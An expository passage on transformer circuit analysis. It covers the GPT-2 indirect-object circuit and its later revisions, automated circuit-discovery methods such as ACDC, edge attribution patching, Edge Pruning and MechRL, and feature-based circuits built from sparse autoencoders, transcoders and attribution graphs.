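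Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only about 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But the simpler circuit was incomplete. When they removed the same random sets or whole groups of heads from both the model and the circuit, the model did much better. When they searched for the sets whose removal produced the largest gap, the simpler circuit and the full one did about equally badly.

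None of these scores covers the MLPs, which the researchers left intact. When they ablated every MLP after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the heads depend on processing that the circuit does not explain.

The circuit did help the researchers find sentences that make the model choose the wrong name. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they repeated the other name too, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

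### What later work confirmed and revised

The clearest correction concerns the location signal, which Wang and colleagues expected to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to break the outputs of the attention layers containing the induction heads into features. The important features in layer 5 instead responded to whether a repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

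They tested this idea without the autoencoder by replacing these layers' outputs at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. In one experiment they changed all the names, added text at the start and changed the distance between the repeated names, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting the outputs to zero. Changing only the word "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%. The original analysis had identified the right heads in this case but had not fully described the information they send.

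*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the negative heads, 10.7, on ordinary text. It found that the head lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers are predicting if the word has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. An ablation that kept only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence on web text. In the name task, the same mechanism happens to suppress the right answer.

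This also explains part of the backup effect, which researchers now call self-repair. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that this accounts for 39% of self-repair on the name task. The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the name movers are copying, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed.

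Self-repair does not require dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in language models trained without dropout, though dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Perhaps 30% of it came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the output, because removing a head tends to shrink the stream and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

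Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the later heads in the circuit already counteract the name movers when the model runs normally, and that ablation only releases this opposition. On the name task, they moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 step by step towards the values they take when the names in the sentence are swapped. As the name movers' signal weakened, the contribution to the correct answer rose almost in a straight line for seven of the ten later heads. If backup heads switched on only when the name movers failed, their contributions should have stayed flat and then jumped. Head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as any other. The result covers only part of the backup effect, since two of the backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response.

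Other models solve the task in the same general way, although the details differ. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the same groups of heads in GPT-2 medium. The negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the repeated name, so it helps the model by lowering the logit of the wrong answer.

They also studied a task in which the model must give the colour of an object from a list. The two tasks shared 78% of their most important heads. The S-inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but sent a noisy signal that did not help. When the researchers made four heads act more as they do on the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The circuit therefore seems to be partly a general mechanism for choosing between items mentioned earlier in a text.

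Tigges and colleagues followed the name task through the training of the Pythia models, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once the main steps had formed, they stayed the same, but the heads that carried them out changed. In the smallest model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped acting as one after about 30 billion, though the model could still do the task. That model's circuit also had no duplicate-token heads. A list of head numbers may therefore apply to only one version of a model, even when the description of the algorithm applies to others.

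## Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment themselves as they worked back through GPT-2 small. Once a researcher has settled on the behaviour, the prompts, the score and the graph, an algorithm can take over the search. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, state the search as an optimisation problem. If G is the full graph and C is a circuit, the aim is to choose C so as to

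minimise E[ D(p_G ‖ p_C) ], subject to 1 − |C| / |G| ≥ c.

Here p_G is the output distribution of the full model, and p_C is that of the circuit when every edge outside it carries its value from the corrupted prompt. D is a measure of the difference between them, usually the KL divergence. |G| and |C| are the numbers of edges in the full model and the circuit, and c, called the sparsity, is the share of edges that the search must remove. A graph with 32,000 edges has 2^32,000 subgraphs, so no program can try them all, and every practical method approximates the search.

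### ACDC: cutting one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced the algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. It takes a graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ, and returns a subgraph.

1. Start with every edge in the circuit, and list the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the first node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value from the corrupted run.
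3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, cut the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.20. ACDC cuts an edge if removing it raises the divergence to 0.23, but keeps it if removing it raises the divergence to 0.30. Since the algorithm compares the divergence after each cut only with the divergence just before it, many small increases can add up.

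The best-known result comes from the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, which covered all five types of component that earlier researchers had found by hand. That run's metric was the probability of the correct numbers minus that of the incorrect ones, instead of the KL divergence, and its threshold was 0.01585.

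Other settings give different circuits. On the name task, a threshold of 0.0575 produced a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 kept 443 edges and added the two negative heads, but also several heads that are not in the circuit found by hand, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead, no threshold recovered the negative heads, because cutting them improves the logit difference.

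No single score worked best on every task. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC's edges matched the hand-found ones over a range of thresholds, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Replacing the KL divergence with the logit difference raised the result from 0.43 to 0.97 on a task about completing Python documentation, but replacing it with the probability difference lowered the result from 0.88 to 0.46 on the greater-than task. The 68-edge circuit therefore came from using a good threshold with a score that did badly across the full range of thresholds.

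The order in which ACDC tests components can also affect its results. When either of two components is enough for the task, as with backup heads, ACDC cuts whichever it tests first and keeps the other. In experiments on induction, Conmy and colleagues got better results after changing the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer.

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. Finding the nine-head circuit took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, with 50 sentences and a simplified graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counted between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per behaviour on a more detailed graph of GPT-2 small. The graph of CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that ACDC cannot handle models with billions of parameters, or more than a few hundred examples.

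A related method works back from the output in the same way but tests whole paths from input to output. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) extend a path only while its effect stays above a threshold. On the name task in GPT-2 small, they recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit found by hand but only 47.6% of its edges. The method did poorly on Qwen2.5, which has more layers and therefore many more paths. The researchers suspect that the search found too few edges.

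### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate from calculus. Suppose an edge carries the vector e in the clean run and e′ in the corrupted run, and L is the score. The exact effect of corrupting the edge is L(e′) − L(e). For a small change, this is approximately

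L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

The last term is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in e changes. Programs compute gradients with a backward pass, which works from the output back through the model and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) gets the gradient for every edge from one backward pass. A component's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry, so a small change to any of those edges changes the input by the same amount, and they all share the gradient at that input. EAP takes pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, a score, and the number of edges to keep, k.

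1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the outputs again.
3. Make one backward pass from the clean run's score, and save the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, number by number, and add up the products.
5. Average over the prompt pairs, rank the edges by the absolute size of the result, and keep the top k.

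Take an invented edge that carries only two numbers. The sender outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, so the change is (−1.5, 0.5). If the gradient at the receiver is (0.8, −0.4), the estimate is

(−1.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = −1.4.

EAP therefore predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.4. To score another edge into the same receiver, the program reuses (0.8, −0.4) with a different sender's change.

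The estimates can be poor. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of patching each edge and found an R² of 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. The estimates also tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that EAP only has to put the edges in roughly the right order. On the Python task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the match further.

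Edge attribution patching (EAP) cannot use the KL divergence from the original model as its metric. In the clean run the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Researchers must use a metric such as the logit difference instead.

### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

Any score can have the same problem at particular edges. Suppose an edge carries a single number a, and the score is 3 × min(a, 1), so raising a above 1 has no further effect. If a is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, corrupting the edge lowers the score from 3 to 0. But the gradient at a = 2 is 0, so EAP estimates an effect of 0 and misses the edge.

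Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repair this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over points between the two inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, changes the third step of EAP:

1. Mix the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, from mostly corrupted to fully clean.
2. Run the model on each mixture and make a backward pass.
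3. Average the gradients at each component's input, then multiply by the change in the sender's output as before.

With five mixtures, the value of a in the example might be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 3 at the first two values and 0 at the others, so the average is 1.2. Multiplying this average by the change of −2 gives −2.4, which is much closer to the true effect of −3. More mixtures would bring the estimate closer still.

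Mixing the whole input can also reveal backup components, which even a perfect estimate of a single edge's effect would miss. As the input moves towards the corrupted prompt, the signals from a component and its backup weaken together, and at some point the score starts to depend on each of them.

Hanna and colleagues used five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. They also changed how edges are chosen. Their program starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far, so every part of the circuit connects to the output. Across six tasks, EAP-IG generally found more faithful circuits than EAP, which failed on subject–verb agreement.

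### Correcting the estimate

Another repair estimates how much the gradient itself will change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply it to whole attention heads and neurons, not to edges. If δ is the change in a component's activation and g is the gradient, the corrected estimate is

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. The new term measures how the score curves in the direction of the patch. A program can compute it with one extra backward pass, without building the whole table. Unlike EAP's single backward pass, however, this one has to be repeated for each component.

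Most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. Earlier corrections accounted only for the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's and almost uncorrelated with it. Using a neuron's own curvature as the correction produced errors above 750%.

They tested the correction on the five components with the largest true effects in each task. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

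| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Pythia-410M, the single correction more than doubled the error. The patch changed the activation so much that the curvature at the starting point poorly approximated the curvature along the rest of the path. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps and recalculating at each one fixed this. Small steps also help when the gradient at the starting point is flat, because the curvature there may be zero too. On factual recall, though, even the five-step correction left most of the error.

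For head 4.11, one of the previous-token heads in the name circuit, attribution patching gave less than a quarter of the true effect and ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th. A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be wrong. The ratio for this head was 1.32, and Zhang and Wang recommend checking anything above 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that cutoff flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

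A researcher can also correct the estimates by patching a small sample of components exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. They measure the errors in the sample, add the median error to all the other estimates, and use the remaining runs to patch the components with the largest estimated effects. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using every run on the components with the largest estimates. The method also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit test changes many components together.

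### Edge Pruning: learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, searches for a set of edges that works well as a set. It gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the clean signal gets through. If yⱼ is component j's output in the circuit, ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt and zⱼᵢ is the mask on the edge from j to i, then component i receives

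Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ].

A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 replaces its signal with the one from the corrupted prompt. Masks can also take values in between, so a program can improve them gradually using gradients. The method takes clean prompts, corrupted prompts and a target sparsity as inputs.

1. Freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask.
2. Run the corrupted prompts and save the outputs.
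3. Run the clean prompts through the masked model and measure the KL divergence from the original model's output.
4. Adjust the masks to reduce the divergence plus a penalty for missing the sparsity target, and raise the target as training proceeds.
5. After many rounds, set each mask to 0 or 1, using a cutoff such as 0.5. The edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

High sparsity was hard to reach with the masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set, each of which can switch off all of one component's outgoing edges at once.

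The method's main drawback is its memory use. Each component may receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program must store those outputs separately instead of keeping one running total. Training can be split across several GPUs, which let Bhaskar and colleagues apply the method to CodeLlama-13B. They studied how the model evaluates logical expressions such as "True and not False", either from an instruction or from a few worked examples, and found a circuit for each kind of prompt. Each circuit matched the full model's performance with about 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,500. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each also worked well with the other kind of prompt. On GPT-2 small, the method could use 100,000 examples of the name task.

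A search that trains masks may find a circuit that produces the behaviour differently from the full model. Conmy and colleagues saw signs of this with an older method that learns masks for components instead of edges. They scrambled a model's weights so that it could no longer continue repeated text, yet the method still recovered some of that behaviour, especially when it replaced the activations of removed components with zeros.

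### Combining attribution and pruning

Attribution can discard edges that matter mainly in combination with others. On the name task, Syed and colleagues found that edges from the S-inhibition, previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads had scores centred around zero, while edges from the name movers, which write the answer directly, stood out clearly. A strict cutoff therefore tends to keep the name movers' edges and drop those from the earlier heads they depend on.

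Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, use EAP only as a loose filter. They remove the lowest-scoring edges, use the remaining scores to set the starting values of the masks, and then run Edge Pruning. At the same final sparsity of about 94%, the hybrid kept all four S-inhibition heads, while EAP alone lost some.

| Method | Circuit's logit difference | Time on one H100 GPU |
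|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid came close to Edge Pruning's result in 46% less time. Gu and colleagues tested it only on the name task in GPT-2 small and did not tune the filter. The filter is the main risk, since the second stage cannot recover an edge that the filter has removed.

### MechRL: learning how to search

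All of these methods run a new search for each behaviour. Khadka instead trained one neural network, called a policy, to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. Khadka used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The twelve training behaviours were four versions each of the name task, the greater-than task and the Python task.

1. EAP-IG scores the roughly 32,000 edges, and the search keeps the top 3,000 as candidates.
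2. The policy receives each edge's score, rank, layers and type, along with which edges remain and how faithful the current circuit is.
3. It cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cuts every edge leaving one component, or stops.
4. After each cut, one run of the model measures the new circuit's faithfulness.
5. When the policy stops, the remaining edges are the circuit. Khadka ran the search sixteen times per behaviour and kept the most faithful result.

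Faithfulness here is f = 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is cut. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. At each step, the policy's reward is the change in

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ max(0, τ − f).

The first term rewards a small circuit, where k is the number of edges left and K is the number of candidate edges, 3,000. The second heavily penalizes a circuit if its faithfulness falls below a target τ, which Khadka set slightly below what all the candidates could achieve together. The weights w and λ balance the two terms.

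Khadka then froze the policy and tried it on seven behaviours it had not trained on. It found a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" that scored 0.997 with 628 edges. A simple logic problem was harder, with a score of 0.826 and 1,175 edges. After brief extra training on each behaviour, the logic circuit's score rose to 0.92 and its size fell to 290 edges. Policies trained from scratch ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger, even after more than twice as much training on the new behaviour. This suggests that the original policy had learned something general about pruning.

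The circuits also contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had named, such as 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement. Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. In each circuit, between 30% and 50% of the edges ranked too low to appear in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

However, the policy was not the best search method for any single purpose. Khadka compared it with ACDC and EAP-IG on ten behaviours, aiming for a faithfulness of at least 0.9, and the table shows four of them. "Runs" is the number of forward passes through GPT-2 small, and the EAP-IG column gives the better of two scoring choices.

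| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 211 edges, 11,918 runs | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 runs |
| Greater-than | 84 edges, 4,383 runs | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 runs |
| Simple logic problem | 108 edges, 7,682 runs | not reached with 3,000 edges | 290 edges, 2,446 runs |
| Capital cities | not reached (best 0.72), 5,171 runs | 3,000 edges | 650 edges (0.89), 2,364 runs |

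ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten behaviours, and EAP-IG needed no further runs once it had scored the edges. Training the policy took about 600,000 runs. The trained policy then averaged about 2,500 runs per behaviour, compared with about 8,300 for ACDC, so it would need to search about 100 behaviours before it saved any runs overall. The extra training that produced its smaller circuits on new behaviours took another 40,000 runs each time, and with that included the policy uses more runs per behaviour than ACDC.

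The method also depends on EAP-IG's filter. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it needed about 16,000 candidate edges, too many for the policy to handle. This problem would be worse in a larger model.

### Choosing a method

ACDC is a good choice for finding a small circuit to study by hand in a model the size of GPT-2 small. It is worth running with several thresholds, scores and orders, because an edge that appears under only one setting is weak evidence about the mechanism.

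EAP-IG suits a first look at a model of any size, and it is often the only practical way to compare many behaviours. Its highest-scoring edges still need checking with real patches. Researchers who only need to know which heads or neurons matter can use the second-order correction to choose which estimates to check first, and a sample of exact measurements to improve the rest.

Edge Pruning is better when the circuit has to reproduce the model's behaviour closely, when there are thousands of examples, or when the model has billions of parameters and several GPUs are available. With less computing power, a researcher can filter the edges with EAP-IG first. The filter should keep enough edges to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly when run together, because otherwise no later search among them can find a faithful circuit.

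MechRL is currently more useful for research on search methods than for finding a particular circuit. A learned policy would be more attractive if it worked without the filter and needed little extra training, especially for someone who wanted circuits for hundreds of behaviours in the same model.

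## Building circuits from learned features

A search over attention heads and MLPs can return a small circuit that is still hard to explain, because one component often does several unrelated jobs. The image-model neuron that responded to both cats and cars is a typical example. A researcher can show that such a neuron matters without knowing which of its roles the network is using. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, discusses a likely cause called superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers have therefore tried to build circuits from learned features instead.

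### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that helped correct the account of the location signal in the name circuit, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features on any one input. The constant b is the same for every input. The error, ε(x), is the part of x that the features and b don't reproduce. Training favours a small error and few active features. Nobody chooses the features in advance. There are far more features than numbers in the activation (64 times as many in the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a small language model).

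Their method for finding a circuit treats the features as part of the model:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and score how much it prefers one verb form to the other.
2. Split the activations throughout the model into features and errors. Each feature, and each error, becomes a node at each token position.
3. Estimate how much the score would change if each node took its value from the other prompt, using averaged gradients as EAP-IG does.
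4. Keep the nodes and edges whose average effect exceeds a threshold.
5. Label each remaining feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes.
6. Ablate everything outside the circuit and measure what survives.

With the errors kept as nodes, the graph still adds up to the original model. If an error node has a large effect, the features do not describe something important that happened there.

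### Results on subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on sentences where the verb must agree with a subject that may be several words away. Their faithfulness score is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the average score with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, m(M) is the full model's score, and m(∅) is the score with every node ablated. In Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, 500 nodes were enough to explain most of the performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 50,000 to explain half. The figures for Pythia-70M were 100 and 1,500.

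These counts make features look somewhat better than they are. An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged performance. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

The circuits that people read were smaller still. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", which should continue with "have", Marks and colleagues studied an 86-node circuit in Pythia-70M. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause about the teacher, where the model needs the subject's number to choose the verb. The algorithm is sensible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. Marks and colleagues had set the threshold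 to keep the number of nodes manageable.

### Removing unwanted features from a classifier

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues introduced alongside their circuits, removes a classifier's reliance on information it should ignore. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifiers could therefore do well by detecting gender, and they mostly relied on it.

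The researchers found a feature circuit for each classifier, inspected its features, and set to zero those they judged irrelevant to profession. This removed 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. They then retrained the final classification layer on the same biased biographies. The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy should be close to 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

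| Classifier | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% | 81.9% | 61.9% | 67.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 87.5% | 82.3% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 54.0% | 51.5% | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 52.0% | 52.4% | 93.1% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
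| Trained on balanced data | 49.4% | 50.6% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

After retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. The researchers could not do the same with neurons because almost none were interpretable enough to judge. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, Pythia's worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

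The experiment is a favourable case because gendered language is easy to recognise and clearly irrelevant to the task. A reviewer may find it harder to judge features when a classifier's flaw is subtle.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one place in a model, but not how an MLP turns one set of features into the next. Each feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so the influence of one feature on another changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with transcoders. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output using a wider layer in which few features are active at once, so it can be used in place of the MLP.

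Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended the idea with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of their own layer's MLP and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer l is

ŷₗ = Σₖ Wₖₗ aₖ, with k running from 1 to l,

where aₖ contains the feature activations at layer k and Wₖₗ determines what they add at layer l. Replacing every MLP in this way gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had limited the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

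Since 50% is too low for studying a particular answer, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. This model adds back the error at every layer and position, and keeps the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. Its output then matches the original model's exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the features describe the right mechanism. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match also holds only for that prompt, because the errors are specific to the input.

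### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model reaches its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. With attention and rescaling held fixed, the edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t. If aₛ is 4 and w is 0.5, s contributes 2 to t's input. Adding up all the edges into t gives its total input exactly. A program then prunes the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour, and a person labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

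For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed several parallel paths. One found the last digit of the answer, using features that respond to a 6 being added to a 9. Others estimated the size of the sum, and late features combined the results into 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model. When they reversed the sign of the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98, apparently adding 9 to 9 while keeping the correct tens digit. Reversing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum, but the graph did not predict the exact answers.

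Broader tests also gave mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the original and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). The differences grew from layer to layer, so the graphs are more reliable for neighbouring layers than for distant ones.

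### What circuit-tracer automates

In May 2025, Anthropic announced an open-source version of the method, a library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer*. Given a prompt, a supported model and trained transcoders for it, the library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it in a browser and runs interventions on chosen features. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters. It does not train the transcoders, and people still do most of the labelling and grouping of features.

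Hanna and colleagues used it to study how Gemma-2-2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between the features for Dallas and the answer, "Austin". They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and added features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, at ten times their usual strength. "Sacramento" became the top answer with a probability of 30%, and "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. The features can control which state the answer belongs to, but because the changes were so large, the experiment is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them.

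### What the graphs leave out

**Reconstruction error.** Even with 30 million features, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graph represents this error as nodes with no incoming edges, so an explanation that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

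The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it does not explain how they form. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the probability of "Sally" as the next word, but not that an induction head attended to it because it followed the earlier "Aunt". The older methods could explain this step, which is the interesting part of the mechanism. The standard interventions do not reveal the omission because they also hold attention patterns fixed.

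**Inactive features.** A feature may matter because something has switched it off. When Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a famous name, for instance, some features suppress others that would make it say it cannot answer. Graphs show only active features by default, so researchers have to find such cases by comparing prompts.

### Reducing the error

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how transcoder error varies across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. When every layer could use ten features per token, the transcoder failed to reproduce 27.6% of the variation in MLP outputs on average. The error was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then let the layers share 360 features per token, so that harder layers could use more. The average error fell only to 27.1%, but error in the hardest layers fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and more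 of the output in the graphs could be traced to features instead of errors. Anthropic's original type of transcoder had a higher error, 32.2%, despite using more features.

A lower error does not guarantee a better explanation. Lange and colleagues show why in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They built a small network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

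where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly but used no second-layer features at all. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, so a circuit built from them would miss the intermediate step.

The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalizes an active feature only slightly for writing to another layer, but penalizes activating a second feature more. The same property makes cross-layer graphs easier to read. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Lange and colleagues found that nearly all contributions in cross-layer graphs for Gemma-2-2B came from the first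 two layers, while contributions in graphs built with separate transcoders were spread fairly evenly across layers. This suggests that graphs of real models may skip steps too, but nobody knows Gemma's true circuits well enough to confirm it.

### Returning to neurons

Using the model's own neurons also avoids reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave almost perfect faithfulness on the subject–verb tasks, using the same normalised score. Much of the difference from the earlier count of 50,000 comes from how the two studies defined a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the individual numbers in the outputs of the model's layers. Arora and colleagues used the values inside each MLP, just after the nonlinear function, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs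 did. A better gradient method closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. The two studies used different models, so their counts are not directly comparable.

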